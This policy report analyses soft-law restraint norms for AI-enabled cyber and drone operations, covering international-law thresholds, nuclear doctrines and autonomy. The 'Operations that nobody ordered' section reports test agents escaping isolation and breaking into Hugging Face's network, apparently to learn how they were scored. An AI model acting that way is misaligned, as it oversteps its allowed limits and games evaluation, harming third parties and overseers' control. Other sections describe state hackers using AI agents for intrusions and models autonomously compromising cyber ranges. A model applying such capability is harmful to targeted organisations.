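# Soft-law restraint norms for AI-enabled cyber and drone operations below the nuclear and armed-attack thresholds

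## Soft law and the thresholds in force today

A soft-law restraint norm is a written political commitment, not legally binding, by which states agree not to carry out a specified kind of operation. This report covers cyber operations, in which a state breaks into or disrupts another state's computer systems, and drone operations, in which it sends unmanned aircraft, boats or ground vehicles. Either kind is AI-enabled when software, once started, chooses targets or next steps without a person approving each one. Many of these operations do modest, temporary or hard-to-trace damage, and so fall short of the level at which international law clearly lets the victim respond with force. During a war, they can also fall short of the conditions under which a nuclear-armed state has said it might use nuclear weapons. What a norm could add depends on where these thresholds lie, who set them, and how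 much the law already forbids below them.

### Soft law, treaty and custom

Soft law consists of written commitments that states accept politically but that do not bind them legally. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, thirty-five governments from both sides of the Cold War promised, among much else, to give notice of large military manoeuvres. A restraint norm is a shared expectation that states will not carry out a particular kind of operation. "Soft law" describes a commitment's form and "restraint norm" its content, so either can occur without the other. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains a restraint but is legally binding, while the Helsinki promise of notice is soft law that does not restrict the manoeuvres themselves.

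A treaty binds the states that consent to it. Customary law binds states generally, whether or not they have signed anything, and forms when states follow a general practice and believe the law requires it (*opinio juris*). A state that breaks a treaty or a customary rule must stop and repair the damage, and the victim may take countermeasures (steps that would otherwise be unlawful) to press it to comply. Breaking a soft-law commitment has none of these consequences, though the victim can cite the text.

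Influence between soft law and binding law runs mostly from soft to binding. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, surveyed national position papers on force in cyberspace and count them as *opinio juris*. A government that publishes its view of what the law requires is therefore helping to make law, even if it signs no treaty. This is why drafters of soft law write "should" where a treaty would have "shall", and why governments argue over the difference.

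The main existing soft law on cyber operations is a list of eleven norms of responsible state behaviour, agreed by consensus in a UN Group of Governmental Experts in 2015 and then endorsed by the General Assembly. States should cooperate on security in the use of information technology; weigh the relevant information after an incident, including the difficulty of attribution; not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts; help one another counter criminal and terrorist use of the technology; respect human rights and privacy online; not damage or impair critical infrastructure; protect their own; answer requests for help from a state whose infrastructure is under attack; protect the integrity of supply chains and limit the spread of malicious tools; report software vulnerabilities responsibly; and not harm the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents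 or use such teams for attacks. Only three of the eleven (on territory, damage to critical infrastructure, and emergency teams) concern what states should not do. The norm against damaging critical infrastructure comes closest to a rule on below-threshold operations, but it covers only activity contrary to a state's existing legal obligations, and the reach of that law is disputed. Its drafters also had public services in mind, so its application to military command systems is doubtful at best. None of the norms mentions drones. The eleven remain the starting text for current UN negotiations.

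### Four legal tests

International lawyers sort hostile acts between states with four tests. People often draw them as a staircase, which is nearly right.

Prohibited intervention comes lowest. One state intervenes unlawfully when it coerces another over something the second is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or its foreign policy. Coercion separates intervention from ordinary pressure and from spying. A state that secretly alters another's vote count intervenes; one that broadcasts slanted news about the election probably does not. (Some governments hold that a cyber intrusion can violate territorial sovereignty even without coercion. The United Kingdom denies that any such separate rule exists.)

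The next threshold is the use of force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". The rule covers only acts for which a state is responsible, whether by its own forces or by an outside group acting under its instructions, direction or control. Governments have long understood "force" to exclude economic measures such as sanctions. Exploding a drone on another state's fuel depot is a use of force on any view. Hardly anyone would say the same of using a drone only to film the depot, though that violates the state's airspace.

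An armed attack triggers the right of self-defence. Article 51 preserves an "inherent right of individual or collective self-defense if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and a state that uses the right must report to the Council immediately. Customary law also requires that force be necessary, meaning that the state could not have stopped or prevented the attack without it, and proportionate, meaning that it is limited to what the defence requires. The response need not use the same means as the attack, and Schmitt and Pakkam find it well settled that a state may answer a sufficiently grave cyber operation with missiles, or missiles with a cyber operation. Governments agree less about whether a state may act first against an imminent attack. Australia and France accept such a right, while the fifty-five members of the African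 Union call the question controversial.

Unlike the other thresholds, armed conflict determines which rules govern the fighting rather than whether a state may fight. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal said in 1995 that an armed conflict exists whenever states resort to armed force between them. This threshold is low enough that two border patrols exchanging fire may start an armed conflict, and so bring in the rules on distinguishing soldiers from civilians, even though on the majority view neither state has suffered an armed attack. Whether a cyber operation alone can start an armed conflict remains unsettled, at least where it destroys nothing.

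### "Scale and effects": Nicaragua and Oil Platforms

The distinction between force and armed attack comes from the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1986). In the 1980s the United States armed, trained and paid the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It defended this as collective self-defence on behalf of El Salvador, arguing that Nicaragua was supplying rebels there. The Court separated "the most grave forms of the use of force (those constituting an armed attack)" from less grave ones, and held that only the victim of an armed attack may defend itself by force or ask others to help.

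The Court distinguished armed attacks from lesser uses of force by their scale and effects. When a state sends an armed band across a border, the operation is an armed attack if its scale and effects would have made it one had regular troops carried it out. A mere "frontier incident" does not qualify. The Court set no minimum for deaths, area affected or duration.

The facts of the Nicaragua case fall under several of the tests. Paying the contras was intervention, but not in itself a use of force. Arming and training them was a use of force, although neither is violent in itself. Supplying weapons to rebels in El Salvador, as Nicaragua was accused of doing, was not an armed attack, so El Salvador had no right of self-defence for the United States to share. Judge Robert Jennings objected in dissent that this leaves a large area in which a victim may not answer force with force, while the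 UN collective security meant to protect it is absent. Modern complaints about a "gap" mostly apply the same objection to newer weapons.

In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice (2003) applied the test to incidents that look much more like today's deniable operations. They took place in the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq war. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of the crew. Three days later US destroyers wrecked two Iranian oil platforms. On 14 April 1988 the warship USS *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine, which injured ten sailors. Four days later US forces attacked two more Iranian oil complexes in a wider operation that also struck two Iranian frigates. The United States claimed self-defence for both attacks on the oil installations, and the Court rejected the claim both times.

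For deniable operations, the judgment's most important addition to *Nicaragua* concerns proof. A state claiming self-defence must prove both that an armed attack occurred and who committed it. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether Iran or Iraq had fired the missile, only whether the United States had proved that Iran did. It found the evidence insufficient because the satellite images were not clear enough, the witness had given his statement ten years after the event, and the shipping and press reports were second-hand. The United States had a better case on the mine, since other mines in the same waters carried serial numbers matching those found aboard an Iranian vessel. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive."

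The Court also considered aim. It reasoned that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have picked out that tanker, and that nobody had shown that an earlier mine strike was meant for an American ship. This reasoning is hard to apply to malware that spreads by itself, or to a drone that finds its target after launch. A strict reading would let the sender benefit from its own imprecision.

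The Court found that the 1987 incidents, even taken together, did not amount to an armed attack. But it did not rule out that "the mining of a single military vessel might be sufficient". The threshold of scale is therefore higher than a frontier incident, but possibly as low as an attack on one ship.

Finally, the Court held that necessity is a strict and objective requirement that leaves no room for a state's own discretion. The United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines but never about military activity on the platforms, and its forces had hit one platform as a "target of opportunity", neither of which suggested that the attacks were necessary. The judges also found the 1988 response disproportionate. They compared the whole American operation with the mine strike, which had damaged one ship and killed no one, and concluded that the strike did not justify that much destruction.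 In a separate opinion, Judge Bruno Simma proposed that a victim of force below the armed-attack level could use limited force in defence, but the Court did not take up his proposal.

### How the Tallinn Manual carries the test into cyberspace

Neither judgment was about computers, and a group of legal experts did most of the work of adapting them to cyber operations. NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn convened the group after hostile cyber operations hit Estonia in 2007. The second manual, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (2017), kept the first manual's (2013) rules on force almost unchanged. The experts wrote in a personal capacity, and the manual is not legally binding.

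In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that the Charter's rules apply to any use of force "regardless of the weapons employed", so a cyber operation can in principle be a use of force. Under the manual's Rule 69, it is one when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as a use of force. Under Rule 71, scale and effects also determine whether it is an armed attack. The Court devised this test for armed attacks, and the experts applied it to the lower threshold because they reasoned that every armed attack is also a use of force. States now use the same test for both thresholds, which differ only in that an armed attack must be graver.

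For destructive operations this works well enough. Poland gives the example of permanent and significant damage to a power plant, and Israel that of hacking a railway to make trains collide. New Zealand names the disabling of a reactor's cooling, with serious damage and loss of life, as a case that would reach armed attack. The trouble starts when nothing burns. For those cases the experts listed the factors that they expected governments to weigh when deciding whether an operation is force:

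- **Severity**: how much harm it does to people, property and important national interests. This is the only factor that can settle the matter alone.
- **Immediacy**: how quickly the effects follow, and so how little time remains to settle things peacefully.
- **Directness**: how short the causal chain is between the operation and the harm.
- **Invasiveness**: how far the operation intrudes into the target state's systems, especially protected ones.
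- **Measurability**: whether anyone can count or verify the effects.
- **Military character**: how closely the operation connects with military activity.
- **State involvement**: how deeply a government took part.
- **Presumptive legality**: whether the act belongs to a type that the law generally permits, such as propaganda, espionage or economic pressure.

The first manual also listed the political climate, whether the operation looks like a prelude to military force, the attacker's identity and record, and the nature of the target. This open-ended list is a forecast of how governments will judge an operation, not a legal definition. To illustrate how the factors are weighed, Schmitt and Pakkam write that a highly invasive operation that causes only a temporary denial of service would probably not count as force, while one that cripples a national economy might.

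How far have governments taken this up? Quite far on the approach, and less on the details. Schmitt and Pakkam find no state that objects to "scale and effects", and NATO and the African Union have both adopted it. But governments pick different factors and add their own. Denmark calls the Tallinn factors useful reference points while noting that few states have endorsed them. NATO's cyber doctrine includes the reversibility of effects, which the Tallinn list lacks. (Schmitt was general editor of both manuals, so one should allow for some interest in finding that states agree with them. He and Pakkam do concede that there is "no consensus recipe".)

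States disagree most about operations that cause no physical damage. The Netherlands does not rule out that a very serious financial or economic impact could count as force, and Norway says the same of digital sabotage against the banking system. France goes further, accepting that considerable economic damage can amount to an armed attack. Singapore would treat a sustained, long-term outage of its critical infrastructure as an armed attack. The United States ties force to operations that cause death, injury or significant destruction, or that threaten them imminently. Finland says only that the question raised by the collapse of a financial system "merits further consideration."

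### The American view of armed attack

The United States rejects the distinction that *Nicaragua* drew between a use of force and an armed attack. It holds that any unlawful use of force is an armed attack and triggers the right of self-defence. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, applied this position to cyber operations in 2012.

Suppose one state's malware burns out a single large transformer in another state and nobody is hurt. On the majority view, this may well be an unlawful use of force that is not grave enough to be an armed attack. The victim may then protest, expel diplomats or take countermeasures short of force, but it may not bomb the building from which the malware came. On the American view, the victim has a right of self-defence from the start, limited by necessity and proportionality. It may use a small amount of force, but only if measures such as blocking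 network addresses would not end the danger. Proportionality thus restricts forcible responses to minor incidents, as the gravity requirement does in the International Court of Justice's case law.

The appeal is obvious. An attacker cannot escape a forcible reply simply by keeping each blow small. There is a cost, though, because once two thresholds become one, everything hangs on the meaning of "force". A government that held the American view and also counted financial damage as force would be claiming a right to use missiles over a banking outage, subject only to necessity and proportionality. It may not be a coincidence that Washington pairs its low bar for self-defence with a rather physical idea of force, while the Netherlands and Norway, with their looser ideas of force, belong to the majority that keeps a higher bar for armed attack. (France fits the pattern badly.)

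Schmitt and Pakkam call the American position an outlier and know of no other state that has publicly adopted it for cyber operations. The position also solves only part of the problem, because even under it a theft of data, a few hours' outage or an unarmed drone over an airfield is not a use of force.

### Nuclear thresholds that states have declared

The UN Charter does not set a point at which a state may use nuclear weapons. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice could not say whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. Governments instead state publicly when they might use nuclear weapons, in what is called declaratory policy, which they issue unilaterally and can revise.

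Russia's nuclear doctrine is the most detailed. President Putin approved the current version on 19 November 2024, and the Russian Foreign Ministry published the English text as *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). In paragraph 18, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in response to the use of weapons of mass destruction, or to conventional aggression that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The 2020 version set a higher threshold for conventional aggression, requiring a threat to "the very existence of the state" (Arms Control Association, *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*).

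Paragraph 19 then lists five conditions that "enable the possibility" of using nuclear weapons, which is weaker than a promise to use them. Two of these conditions matter most for cyber and drone operations.

Condition (c) covers actions "affecting elements of critically important state or military infrastructure" if disabling those elements would disrupt a response by Russia's nuclear forces. It doesn't specify the means, so it covers malware as well as missiles. Read literally, it requires only that the adversary "affect" such infrastructure, not disable it, so an intruder who has access to an early-warning network but hasn't disrupted it might meet the condition.

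Condition (e) covers reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off)" of means of air and space attack that then cross the Russian border. The examples range from strategic bombers to "unmanned, hypersonic and other aerial vehicles". Russia gives no number for "massive" and no requirement for payload or damage, so a few hundred cheap drones with small explosive charges could meet the condition, just as a fleet of bombers could.

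*Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), interprets the revision as an attempt to intimidate NATO governments and judges that the lower declared threshold did not mean a greater danger of nuclear use in the war in Ukraine. Ukraine has since sent hundreds of drones into Russia in a single night without a nuclear response. This is decent evidence that meeting condition (e) does not automatically trigger nuclear use. It is weaker evidence about (c), because most of those drones were aimed at refineries, depots and airfields, and Russian leaders may see an attack on their warning radars quite differently.

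American policy is shorter and vaguer. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration's statement of nuclear policy, confined nuclear use to "extreme circumstances" in defence of vital interests. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, it departed from the 2010 review by saying that those circumstances could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The 2018 review's examples were attacks on civilian populations or infrastructure, and attacks on nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems. This overlaps with Russia's condition (c), since both governments warn that a non-nuclear attack on nuclear command or warning systems could lead to a nuclear response.

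The Biden administration's 2022 review narrowed the language but kept the option of using nuclear weapons first against non-nuclear attacks. It rejected both a no-first-use pledge and a "sole purpose" policy, under which nuclear weapons would serve only against nuclear attack. TheBlaze's *Pentagon changes postwar policy to allow nuclear strikes against non-nuclear threats* quotes the review's wording on deterring "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". The 2018 review had already left this option open, although the headline suggests a new policy. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* reads both reviews as allowing first use in extreme circumstances against non-nuclear strategic attacks.

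The 2018 language stands for now. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators on 3 March 2026 that he planned no formal posture review and thought the first Trump term's declaratory policy was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. The Pentagon is instead conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review", which the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) still described as forthcoming in August.

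China and France, two other nuclear powers, have declared very different thresholds. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026) reprints their latest statements. China reaffirmed its no-first-use policy in November 2025, having earlier promised never to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". Under that declared policy, every cyber or drone operation is below China's nuclear threshold, whatever it hits. France declares that it would defend its vital interests against aggression from any state in any form, nuclear or not, but declines to define those interests. President Macron said in March 2026 that France's red lines are not clear and cannot be.

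### Two meanings of "below"

"Below the threshold" can therefore mean a hostile operation in peacetime that does not clearly amount to an armed attack, or an operation during a war that does not meet the stated conditions for nuclear use. Writers switch between these meanings, which causes problems because an operation can be below one threshold and above the other.

An operation may cross either the armed-attack or the nuclear threshold without crossing the other. Few governments would call an intrusion into an early-warning network an armed attack if it broke nothing and hurt nobody, but it may still fall within Russia's condition (c), and an American president might see it as the start of a strategic attack. An armoured brigade overrunning a border district is an armed attack on any reading, yet it may stay well below the attacked state's declared conditions for nuclear use. A norm written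 only for operations below armed attack would reasonably leave out the brigade. If it also stopped applying once a war began, it would leave out the intrusion when a misunderstanding about warning systems is most dangerous.

### Is there a gap?

The case for a new norm usually starts from a "gap" in the existing rules. Stated in full, the argument needs at least these premises:

1. Some hostile operations fall below the armed-attack threshold.
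2. The victims of those operations have no adequate lawful answer.
3. Existing law doesn't make clear enough which of those operations states must not carry out.
4. Inside a war, states can't tell well enough which non-nuclear operations might bring a nuclear reply.

The first premise is true on the majority view, and *Oil Platforms* shows that it was true long before software was a concern. A narrower version also holds on the American view, because many hostile operations do not amount to force.

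The second premise is weaker than it sounds. According to Schmitt and Pakkam, a victim below the armed-attack level still has retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats), countermeasures, and in grave cases a plea of necessity. It has no right to use force in another state's territory. This matters little for many cyber operations, where the useful reply is to block, repair or disrupt a server remotely. It also matters less than one would expect for drones, because most lawyers would accept that a state may bring down an intruding drone in its own airspace without first proving an armed attack. The premise holds best for a long series of small, deniable operations that defence and protest fail to stop.

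An operation below the armed-attack threshold gives the target state no right to strike back in self-defence, but it is often still illegal. Some of these operations are unlawful uses of force. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Use of force* adds that an operation that falls short of force may still violate other rules of international law. International law therefore continues to apply below the use-of-force threshold.

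The sceptic can fairly answer the third premise by pointing out that international law is technology-neutral. The Charter applies regardless of the weapon, and three UN expert groups (2013, 2015 and 2021), with all five permanent members of the Security Council taking part, agreed that it governs cyber operations. Cuba's representative warned in 2017 that talk of self-defence in cyberspace would bring in the "Law of the Jungle", but Schmitt and Pakkam find no state that denies the ban on force applies there. The legal tests depend on an operation's consequences, so it makes no legal difference whether a person, a script or a trained model chose the target. On this view, a new norm would add nothing and might do harm by suggesting that the old rules had left something out.

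The sceptic is right that existing rules cover these operations, but the argument that those rules are sufficient is much less convincing. A rule can apply to an operation and still leave its planners unable to tell whether they would cross the legal threshold. Governments disagree about whether effects without physical damage can count as force. They also weigh different factors, and the African Union and the United States both insist on deciding case by case. Yoram Dinstein, a leading scholar of the law of war, wrote that the scale-and-effects assessment leaves states "a large margin of appreciation".

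Vague legal standards can work when courts have applied them often enough. Domestic courts have made "reasonable care" clear enough for drivers to use by deciding thousands of cases. The law on force has had only a handful of judgments, and they come late. The Court ruled on the 1987 platform attacks, for example, sixteen years after they happened. Such judgments give little help to a commander who has to decide within hours. The third premise therefore stands if it means that the law is unclear rather than that no law exists.

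The fourth premise holds only in part. Russia's condition (c) is fairly specific, by the standards of nuclear doctrine, about what an adversary should leave alone. The rest is vague, much of it deliberately. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) urges Washington to keep following the 2018 review and "retain some ambiguity" about what would bring a nuclear response. The Russian Foreign Ministry text lists uncertainty for the adversary among the principles of deterrence. Both governments fear that an exact threshold would invite adversaries to do everything just short of it.

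That fear limits what states will accept in a restraint norm. Nuclear powers that have chosen to keep their thresholds vague will not clarify them for a voluntary text. They might more readily agree on a description of operations that none of them will carry out, because that would not require them to reveal how they would respond to such operations.

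## What autonomy and speed change

A restraint norm can only influence people who are deciding whether to act, so it matters to its drafters whether a person or a program picks the target, even though the law on force treats both cases the same. With autonomy, software makes some of the decisions about whether to act, and people make others earlier, when they know less about what will follow. Speed leaves people less time to change their minds.

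### Which decisions pass to software

A cyber operation requires decisions about whom to target, how to get in, whether to go in, how far to spread, what to copy, alter or disable, and when to stop. A drone strike requires decisions about where to search, what counts as a target, which object to attack and whether to break off. Software can make any one of these decisions and leave the rest to people. It is therefore more useful to ask which decisions the software made, and whether anyone could have stopped it, than to ask whether an operation "is autonomous".

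Software is automated when it follows rules written in advance, as a firewall does when it blocks an address after ten failed log-ins. In an autonomous operation, the software makes its own choices. The operation is supervised if a person watches and can intervene, but the software continues unless that person objects. It is unsupervised if nobody is watching or nobody could intervene in time. Military writers call these arrangements "on the loop" and "out of the loop", and use "in the loop" when a person must approve each step.

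Governments define autonomous weapons differently. The US Defense Department counts any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator could override it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that this includes missile interceptors and even landmines. A UN expert group's 2026 definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons adds loss of life as a criterion, which would exclude most cyber operations. Britain once defined autonomous systems as those able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. A norm that restrained "autonomous weapons" would encourage governments to adopt similarly narrow definitions. The norm can avoid this problem by describing the acts that need a human decision.

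A landmine also differs from an AI agent because the person who lays it, though absent when it explodes, has already fixed what will set it off. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, compare three civilians who attack an enemy's computers in wartime. The first uses a language model to draft the code and launches the attack himself. The second approves each step that an agent proposes. The third gives a team of agents a goal, starts them and leaves. The law on civilians who join the fighting requires a person whose act directly causes the harm, or forms part of a coordinated operation that does. The first two civilians meet this test. The third does not, because the software makes the operative decisions after that person has gone, and the rules end up classing him with people who design or manufacture weapons. This argument concerns only civilians,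 but its underlying measure, how much a person had settled at launch, is just as useful for soldiers and spies.

### What state hackers already delegate

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude AI models to spy on roughly thirty organisations, including technology firms, financial institutions and government agencies. The company calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

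People still chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, the software worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in.

The 80-to-90 figure is the company's own estimate, which it drew from request volumes and patterns of activity, and it measures effort rather than importance. The few decisions that people kept were the ones that made the operation more serious. By share of labour GTG-1002 was mostly autonomous, yet a human stood at nearly every point where a restraint norm would want one. (The operators may have had little choice. Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work and discoveries that were already public, so somebody had to check.)

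Others have since copied the arrangement. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, lone activists and state services using the same operating model, in which people still set targets and review what the software took. In one Russian espionage operation, the human mainly refined the automated workflows when needed, a role further removed from approving individual acts.

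Cyber operations have also become faster. In November 2026 Microsoft said that Chinese and North Korean state groups had begun using ARTEX, a freely available framework in which an operator sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that one Chinese group went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and that in another case an agent took five minutes to get from its first search to stolen data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) notes that such tools are noisy and so easier to detect, but warns that this may not last.

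All of these cases are espionage or theft, so they provide little evidence about whether a state would let software *destroy* something unsupervised. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, found no public evidence that any military had deployed a fully autonomous cyber agent. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors used autonomous capabilities against several government bodies in an Asian country in August 2026. This claim is second-hand, comes from a consultancy arguing for more American investment in such systems, and does not specify which decisions the operators still made.

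### What the software can do alone

Controlled tests give a better idea of what states *could* delegate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has four sections and about twenty machines, according to NIST, the US standards agency. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The AI model being tested starts with access to the network, which nobody defends.

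AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that within weeks a newer version finished 6 of 10 attempts and solved another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

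AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, though AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

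Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists three caveats to the result: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI team responded to the intrusion, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

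The most important consequence for a norm is that keeping human approvals, like those in GTG-1002, is becoming a choice that a state can promise to make. In 2025 operators needed people at those points partly because the software was unreliable, and that reason weakens as the software improves.

### Drones in Ukraine

In the Ukraine war, drones have become autonomous mainly in the last stretch of flight. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot just before impact, so both sides have fitted drones with cameras and software that track a target the pilot has marked and steer to it without the link. The pilot still chooses the target, but nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost.

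Some claims go further. The Ukrainian manufacturer Saker said in 2023 that its drones had carried out attacks without human involvement on a small scale. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. Saker had reason to exaggerate, and taking apart a captured drone shows its capabilities but not how it was used. There is clearer evidence of interest in the technology. The Russian hackers in Anthropic's 2026 account stole a complete development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days working out how it worked.

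In the well-supported cases, the cyber operators kept approval at several stages of a campaign that could run for days, whereas the drone pilot gives one approval seconds or minutes before impact and then cannot withdraw it.

### Operations that nobody ordered

Both patterns apply only if somebody wanted the operation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the production network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation published in August 2026 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. Muncaster reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) that models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked "real people and organizations"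 during AISI's tests.

Somebody decided to run these tests, of course. But nobody decided to attack Hugging Face.

If the same incident had involved a military laboratory instead of OpenAI and a foreign ministry instead of Hugging Face, the ministry's logs would look much the same as after a deliberate attack. The laboratory's government would probably still bear legal responsibility for what its own forces' software did, though proving that is a separate problem. But if states had only promised not to *carry out* such operations, that government could sincerely say it had kept its word. The UN norm on territory would not help much either, because it covers what a state *knowingly* allows others to do. A norm for autonomous operations therefore has to include a duty to contain one's own software and stop it if it gets out, as well as a promise to refrain.

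### Sisson's crisis triggers

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, divides a crisis involving military AI into initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis can begin with a technical failure, such as a model error or a distorted signal, or with a government's use of the system. She sorts these uses by intention and by what happens to the target. The examples in this table are invented.

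| | Disruption of function | Destruction of function |
|---|---|---|
| **Intentional** | A navy jams the control links of a rival's patrol drones. | An intelligence service uses malware to wreck the motors of a pumping station. |
| **Accidental or unauthorised** | A test agent escapes and locks a foreign ministry out of its email. | A patrol drone mistakes a fishing boat for a threat and rams it. |

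The victim can identify an operation's effect far more easily than the intent behind it. Engineers can usually establish within days whether something has broken or only stopped working, but the evidence of intent is in the other side's offices and servers. Sisson similarly writes that other states observe both failures and deliberate uses as *actions* by a military platform. This counts against a norm that prohibits only intentional operations, since every accused state would plead accident. A better rule would cover the act regardless of intent and give the accused state some credit for reporting the accident and stopping it.

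Espionage like GTG-1002 fits the grid badly because it neither disrupts nor destroys anything, though the victim may take it for preparation to do so. The "accidental or unauthorised" category is also a problem because it covers quite different events. A drone that misreads a boat has malfunctioned, while the agents that entered Hugging Face worked fairly well but pursued something nobody had asked for. A repair that prevents one kind of event may not prevent the other.

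Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who responds to Sisson in the same publication, suggests that the United States and China agree on definitions for all four boxes and on a standard procedure for notifying each other when AI-enabled platforms cause unintended effects. This seems right, but the procedure would work only if someone in the government knew about the accident in time to report it.

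### Two automated defences

Suppose states A and B, neighbours on bad terms, each protect their military networks with software that may disable any foreign server it identifies as the source of an attack. Each has already gained access to many of the other's systems.

At 02:00 a criminal gang uses a rented server in country B to flood one of country A's logistics networks with traffic. A's software disables the server. The server also carried position reports for B's coastal drones, so B's software classifies the loss as an attack by A and disables the relay through which A controls its patrol drones. Two of the patrol drones lose contact and, as programmed, fly straight home through B's airspace. B's air defences, which switched to automatic when the position reports stopped, shoot both down. At 02:05 a duty officer in each capital phones a minister and reports, in good faith, that the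 other side attacked and that the country's own systems only responded.

Whether an exchange grows or dies out depends on how large each reply is relative to the damage it answers. Suppose each system answers with *r* times the damage it registers, so that the *n*th reply is *r*ⁿ times as large as the original incident. If a reply takes twenty seconds, fifteen replies fit into five minutes. The fifteenth is less than 4 percent as large as the original incident if *r* = 0.8, and about fifty-one times as large if *r* = 1.3.

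Even if neither side is reckless, *r* can exceed 1. Each side counts all the damage it suffers, including knock-on effects, but estimates the damage it inflicts from what it meant to hit. A meant to disable one server, but B lost track of its coastal drones. Two systems that both aim for an equal reply can therefore escalate.

The model is crude because real systems choose from a fixed set of replies and run out of targets, and *r* would not stay constant. The twenty seconds also depend on access each side had already gained. The ARTEX intrusion took nearly three hours to reach privileged access, and the AISI models usually took longer than that on Zero Energy. An exchange in seconds needs stored access and standing permission to use it. Governments arrange both beforehand and could decide not to combine them.

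Dubber and Lazar think states have a motive to build a system that retaliates even after an enemy has cut off the leadership, because it could deter attack. It should appeal most to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons.

### What a norm would need

Requiring a person to approve every reply that crosses the border works much better than alerting the governments sooner, because the exchange then cannot run at machine speed. If the governments were alerted after two and a half minutes, there would still be time for seven replies before the alert, and with *r* = 1.3 the last would be about six times as large as the original incident.

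Above all, a norm would therefore need to require **human authorisation for defined acts**: disabling, altering or destroying another state's systems, and firing on its people or craft outside one's own territory. The list would have to exclude espionage, because no major power would sign otherwise. Kahl proposes something narrower, a mutual US–Chinese pledge that a human must affirmatively authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters such as air intercepts. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kahl's pledge would have saved the two drones in the example, but not the server or the relay, unless the parties counted a cyber operation as a weapon.

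Authorisation also needs **limits of time and area**. Without them, a minister could approve "defend the network" and learn only months later what that had meant. An authorisation should name the systems or the stretch of sea, the permitted effect and an expiry time. Under the measure from Saito and colleagues, the more a person fixes at launch, the more of the operation is that person's decision. They find that existing technical instruments for governing AI do not record this measure, so a state that wanted to show what its officers had approved would first have to start keeping such records. Expiry times matter most for software because a program can copy itself and keep running, whereas a drone, as Dubber and Lazar observe, runs out of fuel and ammunition.

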